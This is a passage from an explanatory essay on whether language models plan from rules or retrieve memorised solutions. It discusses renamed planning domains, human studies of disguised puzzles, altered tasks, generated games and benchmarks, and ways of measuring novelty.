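("Craves" and "feast" also appear, with other meanings, in the misleading version of Blocksworld, so a model that had memorised Mystery would have the wrong associations for both.)

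Even a program soon saw through the disguise. Fox and Long (1998), in *The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM*, used software that analyses a domain before a planner starts work, without relying on the names, to reveal the structure of Mystery. For each action, the software records which facts about a given object the action removes and which it adds. Feasting, for example, removes the fact that rest craves flounder and adds the fact that rest craves some other food. The object has exchanged one fact for another of the same kind, as anything that moves does. The 2000 version, which also ignores the names, classes such an object as mobile and the things it is paired with as locations, and it derives the map from the preconditions that link the old location to the new one.

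Once the planner had identified a transport problem, it could apply knowledge about transport, such as never picking up a package from its destination. The software also found transport problems where people would be unlikely to look for them. In the PaintWall domain, decorators move between walls and repaint them, subject to rules about which paint can cover which. The software classifies the walls as travellers because each wall passes from one paint to another along permitted routes, so the planner doesn't consider paint jobs that the rules forbid.

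Such know-how can also be wrong. In a domain called Grid, keys are cargo but also open doors, so a robot may have to move a key away from its destination temporarily. Long and Fox say the rule about packages is safe only if nothing in the domain interferes with simple delivery, which the analysis has to establish first. Their program therefore recognises a type of problem, retrieves a rule for it and checks the rule against the domain's actions. It can do this only by examining the actions' preconditions and effects, so a solver that recognises a disguised domain from its structure is already doing some of the reasoning that the disguise is meant to require.

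### What renaming leaves unchanged

The small world with facts P, Q, R and G is isomorphic to this one about an insurance claim, which differs only in its names:

| Action | Original name | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| post the letter | a | letter in hand (P) | letter posted (Q) | letter in hand |
| copy the letter | b | letter in hand (P) | copy on file (R) | nothing |
| complete the claim | c | letter posted, copy on file | claim complete (G) | nothing |

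The plan b, a, c becomes copy, post, complete. Most people could give this order without reading the table, because they know to copy a letter before posting it. When the names are single letters, they have to work out the order from the rules.

Swapping the names "post" and "copy" without changing the rules makes everyday knowledge a handicap. The action called "copy" now uses up the letter, so a solver that relies on common sense and copies first gets stuck.

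### Domains that Gemini recognised without their names

A model can sometimes recognise a familiar domain even when its names have been replaced with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on their obfuscated problems and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For example, it matched a puzzle about pushing things around a grid to the structure of Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

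The number of problems the model solved fell by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If its solutions had depended on recognising the domain, the number should have fallen more in the second group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's ability cannot be reduced to recalling domains. The second group is good evidence for this, since the model solved 134 problems there without any sign of having identified the domain.

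The equal loss of seven problems in each group means less than it seems to. In the recognised group, the whole loss came from Floortile, where the score fell from 25 to 18. The other three domains together totalled 79 in both versions, as a gain of four in Transport offset small losses in Blocksworld and Sokoban. In the other group, four of the seven lost problems were in Childsnack. The model attempted each problem only once, so swings of this size could be chance. It also sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens while working on obfuscated problems, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

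It is also possible that recognition helped a great deal, and that the recognised group would have done far worse without it. Other models' scores on the same eight domains hint at this. In each cell, the score with the original names comes before the score with random strings:

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
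| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the left-hand group and 17% in the right-hand one, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Perhaps these models relied on familiar names in the best-known domains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the same loss by working out which domains they were. But a single bad move can ruin a plan in Sokoban or Floortile, so any extra source of error would cause more failures there, and a more accurate model would lose fewer successes even if it didn't recognize the domains.

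The totals don't show which explanation is right, because nobody controlled which domains the model recognised. An experimenter could control this by naming the domain for the model in a random half of the problems. If this didn't change the score in Rovers, for example, then recognising the domain doesn't help there. In an early experiment of this kind, the Arizona group gave GPT-4 a key to the disguised names, which raised its score on disguised Blocksworld only to 10%.

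A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the standard method of unstacking everything first. It could also follow a standard method in Spanner without ever writing the word "Spanner".

### Renaming a few words at a time

Most experiments replace all the names or none. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, from October 2026, tests partial replacement. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, attempted the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, as meaningless words replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same.

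| Names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26–55% |

Blocksworld has only five kinds of fact and four actions, so replacing a quarter of the names means replacing about two. If the model depended on recognising the domain, its success rate should have dropped suddenly once too few clues remained. A steady decline would suggest that each familiar name helps a little. Forty problems are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline, and the intervals for the two extremes overlap slightly.

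The kind of error is more informative. The model never refused to answer, but as more names changed, it wrote more actions that were malformed or whose preconditions did not hold. The validator also rejected any action written under its old name. These errors could mean that retrieval was failing, but a model that understood the rules and mixed up the new names would make the same ones. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer also left the model little room to check its work. The 16 successes with no original names left are hard to interpret too, because the plans were short and the pool of Blocksworld problems included some whose goal was already met at the start.

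Meaningless symbols sometimes even help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini Flash models to write programs for ten domains, once with ordinary names and once with symbols such as "p2" and "o1". Some programs estimated how far a state was from the goal, to guide a search. Out of each domain's 90 test problems, these programs solved at least three more with symbols in three domains and at least three fewer in two. Other programs chose the next action directly. Symbols helped these programs in one domain and hurt them in two, Blocksworld and Satellite. In three domains, these programs solved all 90 problems even when the model had seen only symbols.

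These gains and losses are less certain than 90 problems per domain would suggest. Each model wrote ten programs of each kind, and the researchers kept the one that did best on small practice problems, so a single lucky program could shift the score on all 90 problems. Still, the experiment shows that models can sometimes write a general method for a domain from its bare rules.

The two studies handled mistakes differently. In the experiment with Qwen, one illegal action made the whole plan fail. Chen and colleagues wrapped each program in code that replaced any illegal action with a random legal one. Their models also had to understand the symbols only once per domain, after which a computer did the bookkeeping. Both results would make sense if strange names mainly disrupt bookkeeping.

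Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, tested reading the rules separately from planning with them. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the plans itself, it solved 33 problems in plain Blocksworld but none of the 100 in Mystery Blocksworld. When it translated the same descriptions into PDDL and left the search to an ordinary planner, 60 of the resulting plans were correct in plain Blocksworld and 70 in Mystery Blocksworld. Renaming therefore hurt the model's planning but not its translation.

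The translation was easy because the descriptions listed every precondition and effect almost in PDDL's own terms. Even so, the result shows that GPT-4o could read the disguised rules well enough to restate them correctly but could not get from them to a plan. Its 33 successes in plain Blocksworld must therefore have depended on something the familiar names supplied.

### People and disguised problems

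Treating failure in a renamed domain as evidence of retrieval assumes that a solver working from the rules would do equally well under any names. This is true of a classical planner but not of people.

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. In one disguise, three monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other. In another, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size. With three discs or globes, every version has only 27 possible states, and the rules correspond exactly. Yet people took about twice as long when the globes changed size as when the monsters passed them around. In 1985, Hayes, Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky reported a wider range of disguises, and the hardest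 took 16 times as long as the plain puzzle, which was the easiest version.

People did badly in the harder versions because the rules were awkward to apply and hard to keep in mind, not because they had lost a memorised answer about monsters. They do much better when they have something to look at and move. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the problem directly solved a version with changing globes in half the time it took others using paper and pencil.

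People are also slow to notice that two problems are the same. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) trained people on a version in which things move, then gave them versions in which things change size. The training made no difference on their first attempt at the second problem and helped only by the third. For these people, a renamed domain was close to a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which identified Sokoban from random strings, was better at recognizing a renamed problem, so the same test is less novel for it.

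The effect is even larger in video games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered the appearance of a simple game so that players could no longer rely on what ladders, keys or spikes usually do. In the most thoroughly masked versions, the time people needed rose from about two minutes to more than 20. This comparison is less direct, because an obfuscated PDDL file still states every rule, whereas the players had no written rules. Masking a ladder therefore removed information about how the game worked, and players must have spent some of the extra time finding out the rules.

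These results make failure in a renamed domain weaker evidence of retrieval. In the earlier example with invented numbers, such a failure favoured retrieval by 3 to 1, but only because renaming did not lower the inferring system's success rate. If strange names cut that rate from 80% to 40%, the inferring system would fail as often as the retrieving system, and a failure would be no evidence for either.

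However, the psychologists mostly measured time, and a person who takes 16 times as long has still solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the nearest equivalent among language models. It wrote much more working on obfuscated problems and kept nearly all of its score, which gives little support to the retrieval explanation. GPT-4 fell from 210 solved problems to 1, which looks very different, but it could not take 16 times as long because it was not trained to write long working. Most people would presumably fail the hardest disguised version of the disc puzzle too if they had only as much time as the plain version takes.

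A low score under tight limits is weak evidence of retrieval by itself. Stronger evidence that GPT-4 relies on retrieval is that it kept failing even when it had corrections or the key to the names, which a person could use to translate them.

### Changing one rule

Renaming tests whether a solver depends on the old words, while changing a rule tests whether it detects that the old plan no longer works. The 1998 competition also had an altered domain, Mprime, which was Mystery with an extra action for passing fuel between locations.

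Suppose action b in the small world needs Q instead of P. In the insurance claim, the office now copies only letters that someone has already posted. The remembered order b, a, c fails at its first step because Q does not hold at the start. The plan is now a, b, c, where a gives Q, b then gives R, and c gives G.

This world differs from the original in more than its names. The original allows two actions at the start and this one allows only action a, a difference that renaming cannot produce. But the new world is also easier, because b is the only possible second move and nothing leads to a dead end. A solver could succeed by doing whatever the rules allow, without looking ahead. Success would show that it had read the new rule, but would be very little evidence that it can plan.

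A different change leaves the domain as difficult as before but doesn't make it new. If b rather than a deletes P, swapping a with b and Q with R restores the original rules. Editing the rule has therefore produced a domain isomorphic to the original.

Whether either change defeats retrieval depends on what the solver has stored. It might have stored the order b, a, c, or a rule that, of the two actions supplying what c needs, the one that deletes P should come second.

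| Change | Correct order | Stored order b, a, c | Stored rule about deleting P |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names for everything | b, a, c under new names | works if the solver matches up the names | works |
| b deletes P instead of a | a, b, c | fails | works |
| b needs Q instead of P | a, b, c | fails | fails |

The stored rule fails in the last case because it still puts *a* second, and *b* can't come before *a*. A solver with a better rule, such as checking each action's requirements before ordering the actions, would succeed in all three cases and would be hard to distinguish from one that plans. No single alteration makes a domain new in every sense, so it is more useful to ask which stored methods a particular change would defeat.

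Test designers can at least check whether one world is a renamed copy of another. If each world has four facts and three actions, there are 24 × 6 = 144 ways to match their names, and a program can try them all in an instant. For larger worlds, comparing simple counts, such as the number of actions possible at the start, often proves that two worlds differ in more than their names.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

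The 2023 experiments by Wu and colleagues, which included the chess positions with knights and bishops exchanged, set the pattern for this kind of test. They covered 11 tasks, each in its usual form and with an altered assumption. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual ones. The researchers inferred that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual form. People would also be slower in base 9, so the drop alone has the same weakness as evidence as a drop after renaming.

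Later studies applied the idea to reasoning models. When Huang, Mohan and colleagues added one-sentence constraints to planning problems in 2025, the models' success rate roughly halved. But a constraint can make a problem harder as well as unfamiliar. Some of these constraints lengthen the plan, and even a solver with no memory of Blocksworld might do worse on a longer problem.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applied the method to competition mathematics, changing problems just enough that the usual solution no longer worked. o1-mini's score fell by about 16% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13%. Some wrong answers came from applying a familiar technique without checking whether it still fitted, the mistake that Long and Fox's program avoids with keys in the Grid domain. The altered problems were also harder, so the fall in scores does not show how much that mistake alone contributed.

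One way around the problem is to make the altered version easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Alan Malek and colleagues rewrote well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. One such puzzle might ask how a farmer can get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them. Models that could solve the original puzzles often failed the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they were relying on memory of the originals. A solver that worked from the stated rules should find the new puzzle easier, so extra difficulty can't explain these failures, which makes them much better evidence of retrieval than a drop in performance after renaming.

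The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models' performance drops much less when a domain is renamed, and it may also drop less when a rule changes.

Wrong answers can also provide evidence of retrieval that the scores leave out. In the small world where b needs Q, the three actions can come in six orders, of which one is correct. If a solver's wrong answers were random guesses among the other five, about a fifth of them would be the old plan b, a, c. If most of them were that plan, the solver would almost certainly be retrieving it. With a 20-step plan, even one exact copy of the old solution would be very hard to explain as an accident. Researchers can therefore choose an alteration that makes the old plan wrong and count how often a solver still gives it.

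## Whether planning domains and games with new rules can be generated

An altered domain keeps most of its old structure, so a solver may have stored a method that still works. A program that generates entire sets of rules might avoid this problem. Barney Pell, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, wrote such a program for board games in 1992.

### Metagame and Turncoat-Chess

Pell's *METAGAME* (1992) argues that winning at chess had stopped being evidence of a program's intelligence, because its programmers had already done most of the analysis. Pell imagines a researcher who will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each win. Experts could recommend champion programs for particular games, such as Deep Thought for chess, but they would have little else to suggest if the game wasn't one of those.

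Pell's solution was a tournament on newly generated games. Each program would receive the rules and have perhaps 24 hours to study them before playing many matches. Its programmer couldn't help during that time, so a winning program would have done the analysis itself.

Pell preferred a generator to human designers because people are unpredictable, and competitors would end up guessing what they might invent. If everyone has the generator, competitors know what kind of game to expect but not which one they will get. Human designers, however, could have tried the games out first to make sure they were worth playing.

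*METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) describes Pell's generator, which covers a class of games that includes checkers, most of chess and most of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The program makes each choice that defines a game at random. For example, when it chooses how a piece moves, the probability is 0.4 for leaping straight to its destination, 0.4 for sliding through empty squares and 0.2 for hopping over other pieces. Both players have the same rules seen from opposite ends of the board, so even a very odd game is likely to be fair.

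The hard part was choosing the class of games. Few of the games would be playable if the generator could produce any rules that a programming language can express, but if it only changed where the pieces start in chess, programmers could analyse every variant in advance.

One of its games, which Pell named Turncoat-Chess, has a 5-by-5 board and three kinds of piece: slugs, termites and fireflies. A player wins by having no legal move at the start of a turn, so players try to get rid of their own pieces. Termites and fireflies change sides when they reach the far end and promote. An obvious plan is to capture all your own pieces with one firefly and then give that firefly away, but Pell noticed that the opponent can spoil this by promoting pieces into slugs and handing those over. Slugs are hard to get rid of because they move badly and don't change sides.

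Nobody could have memorised a strategy for this game before it existed. General methods such as looking several moves ahead still apply, and Pell thought a crude but fast program might beat cleverer ones. This doesn't undermine a test of planning, because looking ahead is a form of planning.

### Sampling a planning domain

Pell assembled his games from parts that people already enjoyed playing with. *Reasoning Core* instead samples planning domains at random. Its generator varies the object types, the number of objects in each fact and the goal. A single difficulty setting controls quantities such as plan length. A later version of *Reasoning Core* names Fast Downward, an ordinary planner, as the external check on planning problems.

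The published example shows how little this can guarantee. Its solution is to apply one action to each of two objects, in either order, because the action has no preconditions and deletes nothing. Adding more objects to the goal would make the plan longer but no harder to find. With ten objects, the plan would take ten actions, and all 3,628,800 orders would work. The world with facts P, Q, R and G needs only three actions, but just one of their six orders works. Plan length is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a problem requires.

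### Why random rules are often trivial or unsolvable

Tom Bylander studied random planning problems in the 1990s and found that almost none have a plan when there are few actions relative to the number of facts. When there are many actions, almost all the problems have a plan, and a program can usually find it without any search, by repeatedly taking an action that brings it closer to the goal.

Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, explains why so many of the unsolvable problems are uninteresting. In his experiments, each action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse the starting value of every fact. If there are n facts, a random action produces any particular part of the goal with probability 1/n. The chance that none of m actions produces it is

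(1 − 1/n)^m

With three actions per fact, each part of the goal has about a 5% chance of being out of reach, however large the world is. On average, about one part will be out of reach in a world with 20 facts. With 200 facts, about ten will be, so the problem will almost certainly be impossible. A solver can detect this from the list of effects, without any planning.

Rintanen removed these cases by making every fact appear about equally often among the actions' effects, both as becoming true and as becoming false. With 20 facts, the solvable problems were hardest at about two actions per fact, and almost every problem was solvable above six. Two of the three planners he tested left some of these small problems unsolved after ten minutes. But solvable problems were rare when there were few actions, so he had to test up to 50,000 candidates to collect a few hundred.

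A random generator therefore has only a narrow range in which its problems are both solvable and hard. Even there, as Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014) point out in *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*, the problems lack recognisable features of real planning, such as finding a route or sharing out resources. They generated hard problems that do have these features. In one family, the task is to visit every place on a random map exactly once. Any two of the n places are connected with probability

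p = (ln n + ln ln n) / n

For 40 places, p is about 0.125, so each place connects to about five others. With far fewer connections there is usually no complete route, and with far more there are so many complete routes that one is easy to find. Problems near the boundary are hard for planners even when they have only a few dozen actions. But the puzzle is famous, so this method generates hard problems without generating new rules.

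### Filters for difficulty

Another way to get a solvable problem is to work forwards from the start. *PDDLFuse* (Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli, 2024) merges two existing domains and then adds or removes preconditions and effects at random. To set a goal, it carries out random actions from the starting state and picks some of the facts that are true at the end. These actions are a valid plan, so the problem must be solvable.

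*PDDLFuse* began with Blocksworld and Gripper, a domain about a robot carrying balls, and repeatedly applied its generation process to its own results. After one round, the planners Fast Downward and LPG both solved all ten domains. After five rounds, Fast Downward solved eight and LPG only four. Plan costs rise with each round according to the paper's text, but they fall in its table, from 15 to 9 for Fast Downward and from 15 to 7 for LPG. The planners may have solved only the easier problems, or the random edits may have created shortcuts. A random walk can also reverse its own steps, so the goal may be very close to the start.

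Most generators therefore need a second filter to remove easy problems. One option is to reject problems that a random player can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* did this with its hand-made levels, running random play for up to a million steps and rejecting any game in which the random player beat a level beyond the tutorial.

The three-action world would fail such a filter because a random player reaches the goal half the time. Half the time it starts with action a and gets stuck. Otherwise it starts with b, eventually does a, and then can only do c, which wins.

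But a problem can easily pass this filter without requiring deeper planning. Suppose a problem consists of 14 separate copies of this world and the goal is to win all of them. A random player succeeds only once in 16,384 attempts, which is below the foundation's limit of 1 in 10,000. Yet a solver that works out the right order once can repeat it 14 times. A better filter would also run some simple strategies, such as always taking the action that achieves the most of the goal, and keep only the worlds in which they fail.

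### Games written by a language model

Language models can also write rules, but Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, say the models are still far from being able to turn descriptions into high-quality planning domains. The models have had more success with simple games. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, built a benchmark called gg-bench by asking OpenAI's o1 for 1,000 two-player games, each with a rulebook and a working program.

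The researchers first removed games that crashed or took more than 100 moves. For each remaining game, they trained a program by having it play against itself, and saved copies at four stages. They kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time, which showed that skill made a difference. This left only 126 games. Language models then played against the weaker copy, which the stronger copy beat 91% of the time on average.

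A language model receives the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and plays each game 30 times. These were the average win rates for models available in early 2025:

| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three models listed are reasoning models, and they won more than three times as often as the others. This fits the idea that writing out reasoning at length helps with unfamiliar rules. o1 ranked first in games it had written itself, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was well within the margin of error.

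It is less clear how new the games are. When Verma and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of o1 to write 1,000 games, only ten passed the filters, and eight of those were near-copies of tic-tac-toe. They conclude that stronger models write better games, so a future model could write a new set once this one becomes too easy. However, the filters narrowed the range of o1's games. Games about choosing numbers rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, while combat games, which are harder to program correctly, fell from 31% to 9%.

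A game that looks original may still be solvable with a familiar strategy. In Isolation, one of the games o1 generated, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to one already taken, and a player with no legal move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side. Mirroring works in many games, so a model that has already learned the strategy can play Isolation perfectly with very little planning.

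Other generators evolve their games by changing existing rules at random, scoring the results and keeping the best for further changes. GAVEL, a system that Graham Todd and colleagues presented in 2024, combines this process with a language model. Researchers working on General Video Game AI, a framework for simple video games with short scripted rules, have generated both levels and rules. According to *Mapping Chess Aesthetics onto Procedurally Generated Chess-Like Games*, researchers often judge generated rules by whether the game can end, and levels by whether the player can reach the goal. Scoring evolved games only on these criteria does not favor games that differ much from the ones the generator started with.

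### Text worlds and familiar words

TextWorld, which Microsoft researchers released in 2018, generates text adventures. It lays out rooms, fills them with objects, works out a chain of actions that leads to a goal and describes the result in English. Each game has a new map and a new task, but doors and keys work as usual unless someone edits the underlying rules.

When a game uses ordinary words, they reveal much of the plan. Before reading any rules, a player who has to get a coin out of a locked chest knows to find the key, unlock the chest and open it. A million houses with puzzles like this would all be instances of one domain, and the solver would already know its rules from training.

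A world's description in everyday language can also leave out some of its rules. In *World State Generator*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) built synthetic worlds in seven domains to produce training data for language models. A program enforces the rules of each world, and they kept only worlds whose goal was reachable. They note that when an action is refused for violating a requirement the description didn't mention, language models often reword the action, get the same refusal and use up their attempts.

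*Reasoning Core* breaks the link between words and rules by using neutral labels. Another way is to keep the ordinary words but give them unusual rules. For instance, the chest might open only while the lamp is out, or the key might dissolve after one use. A solver that relies on everyday knowledge will then produce a recognisably wrong plan.

Neutral labels are hard to keep track of, and misleading words can confuse even someone who is reasoning correctly. A generator could address this by producing each world in three versions, with fitting words, neutral labels and misleading words. The difference in scores between the first two versions would show how much fitting words help, and the difference between the last two would show how much misleading words hurt. A solver that succeeded in all three could not be getting its plan from the words.

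(Pell went the other way with Turncoat-Chess. He replaced some of the generator's internal symbols with names that are easier to remember, and "slug" suits a piece that moves badly.)

### Measures of novelty

The most precise way to check whether one world is a renamed copy of another is to test for isomorphism. A program can represent each world as a network, with points for facts and actions and labelled lines for what each action needs, adds and deletes. The worlds are renamed copies exactly when their networks have the same structure, which standard software can usually check quickly, even for large networks.

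The check is easy to evade, though. Suppose someone adds a fourth action to the three-action world, and that action requires a fact S that never becomes true. The new world is no longer isomorphic to the old one, but the same plans work in both. A generator should therefore remove actions that can never happen before it compares two worlds.

A looser measure is how many mechanics two games share. A mechanic is a rule that players can learn separately, such as keys opening doors. If one game has keys, gravity and paint, and another has keys, gravity and teleporters, they share two of the four mechanics. The result depends on who lists the mechanics. In the PaintWall domain, for example, Long and Fox's software detected that repainting a wall had the same structure as travelling between places, though most people would list the two as different mechanics.

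Verma and colleagues used Dolos, a program for detecting plagiarism, to compare the code of their games with each other. The games' highest similarities to any other game had a median of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median for documents in Dolos's own examples of plagiarism is 0.72. This suggests that o1 didn't write the same program over and over. But two programs with very different code can implement the same game, and the comparison doesn't show whether the games resemble ones on the internet.

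The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* compared solutions instead. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs placed end to end. If L(A) and L(B) are the lengths of the separate programs and L(A, B) is the length of the shared one, the pair fails when

L(A, B) ≤ (L(A) + L(B)) / 2

Suppose the separate programs have 100 and 120 lines, or 220 in total. The pair fails if a single program of 110 lines or fewer solves both games. If the shortest program that solves both has 150 lines, the pair passes, even though sharing code saves 70 lines.

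A program that solves both games also solves the second one alone, so a shared program of 110 lines would prove that the second game's 120-line program was longer than necessary. If both separate programs were already as short as possible, the shared one would need at least 120 lines and the pair could never fail the test. The test therefore works only because real programs contain some unnecessary code. It can detect pairs of games whose solutions are long lists of moves that one general routine could replace.

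It is also lenient. Suppose the shortest solutions really are 100 lines for the first game and 120 for the second, and a program of 121 lines solves both. The pair passes easily, even though someone who had solved the second game would need only one more line to solve the first. Chollet's generalization difficulty would show this, because it measures how much a solver has to add to what it already has. A solver going from the second game to the first adds less than 1% of the shared program, while one going from the first to the second adds 21 lines, or about 17%.

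The result also depends on which code counts towards a program's length. If a ready-made search routine doesn't count, a few lines that call it might solve many of the games, and those games would all look alike.

A set of 135 games has 9,045 pairs to compare, and checking the set against existing games would require solutions to those games as well. None of these measures directly shows how new a game is to a particular model.

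### Rules that are too familiar or too strange

A generator that stays close to known games may produce worlds that a model can solve from memory, while one that strays far from them may produce worlds that nobody can understand, so failure shows very little. This is again Pell's choice between a narrow class and a broad one, and it resembles Povinelli and Henley's objection to new tasks for chimpanzees.

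The dilemma is most serious when the player has to discover the rules. People can do this in a few attempts because they expect objects to fall, collide and stay where they are. In a world where objects did none of these things, people would have little to guide their experiments.

A world's strangeness matters much less when its rules are written down. The three-action world resembles no everyday situation, but anyone can solve it with a pencil, and an ordinary planner can confirm that a solution exists. People are then limited mainly by memory, so strange worlds meant for them should be small. Pell admits that the rules of Turncoat-Chess, which has only three kinds of piece, are hard to remember, let alone play by.

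Even when the rules are familiar, a system may not be able to recall a plan, because the plan may depend on how the rules interact. Suppose a player needs a lamp to explore a dark cellar and a wax key to open a door at the far end, but the lamp melts the wax if the player carries both. The player knows how lamps, keys and wax work but still has to work out an order, perhaps by leaving the lamp beside the door and going back for the key. Worlds of this kind seem the most promising, because a system can recall the individual rules but has to work out the plan. Adventure games contain many puzzles like this, so a generator would have to avoid the well-known ones.

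### Generated and hand-designed worlds

Generated worlds are much cheaper than those designed by people. Verma and colleagues paid $1,162 to have o1 write 1,000 games, or about $9 for each one kept, not counting the cost of training the opponents. The ARC Prize Foundation paid roughly $130–155 to have ten people try a single candidate game, excluding bonuses and the designers' wages. A generator can also produce a new set of games as soon as the old one leaks.

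Generators can, however, repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The August 2026 version of *Reasoning Core* audited two other collections and found serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym, a library of generated puzzles, and in nine generators from SynLogic. One scoring program gave full marks for any answer that wasn't blank, and one generator could state conditions that contradicted its own stored solution. The researchers had corrected their own tasks beforehand, so the audit isn't a fair ranking of the three collections, but it shows that automatically generated problems aren't necessarily correct.

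Hand-designed games can be more varied than generated ones. The ARC-AGI-3 studio required several mechanics in each game and rejected scaling up a single mechanic, which is what a difficulty setting often does. Designers could also watch recordings of people who got stuck and fix whatever was unclear.

Pell wanted a public generator so that researchers would know what they were preparing for, while the foundation hides most of its games so that developers can't prepare for them. Pell's approach made sense when the danger was that a programmer would analyse one game by hand. Today a developer can train a model on millions of games from a public generator, so the class of games may need to be secret as well as the particular game.

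The two methods can also work together. The foundation found that thinking of new games was often harder than building them, and a generator can supply thousands of ideas. Planners and simple recipes could remove the impossible and trivial ones, so people would only have to test the few that remain.

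## Whether training on generated worlds undermines the test

A generator can produce training worlds as easily as test worlds. *Reasoning Core* describes a generator meant for training language models as well as testing them, and claims that it can supply a practically endless stream of new problems. A model might therefore be tested on a new planning domain after practising on a million others from the same program. No plan it had memorized would fit the new domain, but it might succeed by using a method it had learned from the earlier ones.

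### A new sample and a new generator

Suppose a generator can produce 10^38 different worlds, but one of 1,000 methods is enough to solve each of them, and every method is needed equally often. A model that trains on n of these worlds will almost certainly never meet any of them again. The chance that a new world needs a method that didn't come up in training is

(1 − 1/1,000)^n

This is about 37% after 1,000 training worlds and about 0.005% after 10,000. Ten thousand examples could therefore prepare a model for nearly all of the 10^38 worlds, if it learns each method from one or two examples and can tell which method a new world requires.

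The worlds that real generators produce require some methods more often than others. If only one world in 100,000 requires a particular method, a model trained on 10,000 worlds has about a 90% chance of never having encountered it. Worlds that require such rare methods are the most informative test problems, but they are too uncommon to affect an average score much.

A world from a generator not used in training is a harder test. A model trained on Barney Pell's chess-like games learns that pieces leap, slide or hop and that both sides have the same rules. Little of this would help in a planning domain from *Reasoning Core*, where actions have names like "action_0" and there is no opponent.

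Many test worlds are only partly new to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model shouldn't have seen any guides to the sequel, and the challenge was freshly randomized. But the same model had also beaten the original Slay the Spire, which players have discussed online for years, so it had plenty of relevant strategy to draw on.

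### Levels in Procgen

Researchers had already measured the effect of practice on new levels in video games. In 2019, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with randomly generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, they trained programs on each game by trial and error, using between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels they hadn't seen.

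Programs that had trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but in some games closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, adding levels often raised scores on the training levels too, even though the programs had more levels to learn. One likely reason is that a program can memorise 100 levels, but with 10,000 it does better to learn how the obstacles behave.

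Cobbe and colleagues wanted programs that could cope with new levels, so for them a small gap was a success. But the gap doesn't measure how well a program copes with new games. A program that has closed the gap in a maze game may be unable to play the other 15 games, because every level it practised on had the same rules.

Procgen's standard test allows 500 training levels per game at the harder setting, so every program tested has had the same practice. Nobody outside the company that develops a commercial language model can limit its training in this way.

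### Dense sampling and the colour code

Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Each puzzle in the two sets has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are hidden. The designers expected these two precautions to prevent memorisation. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that they no longer do so for reasoning models.

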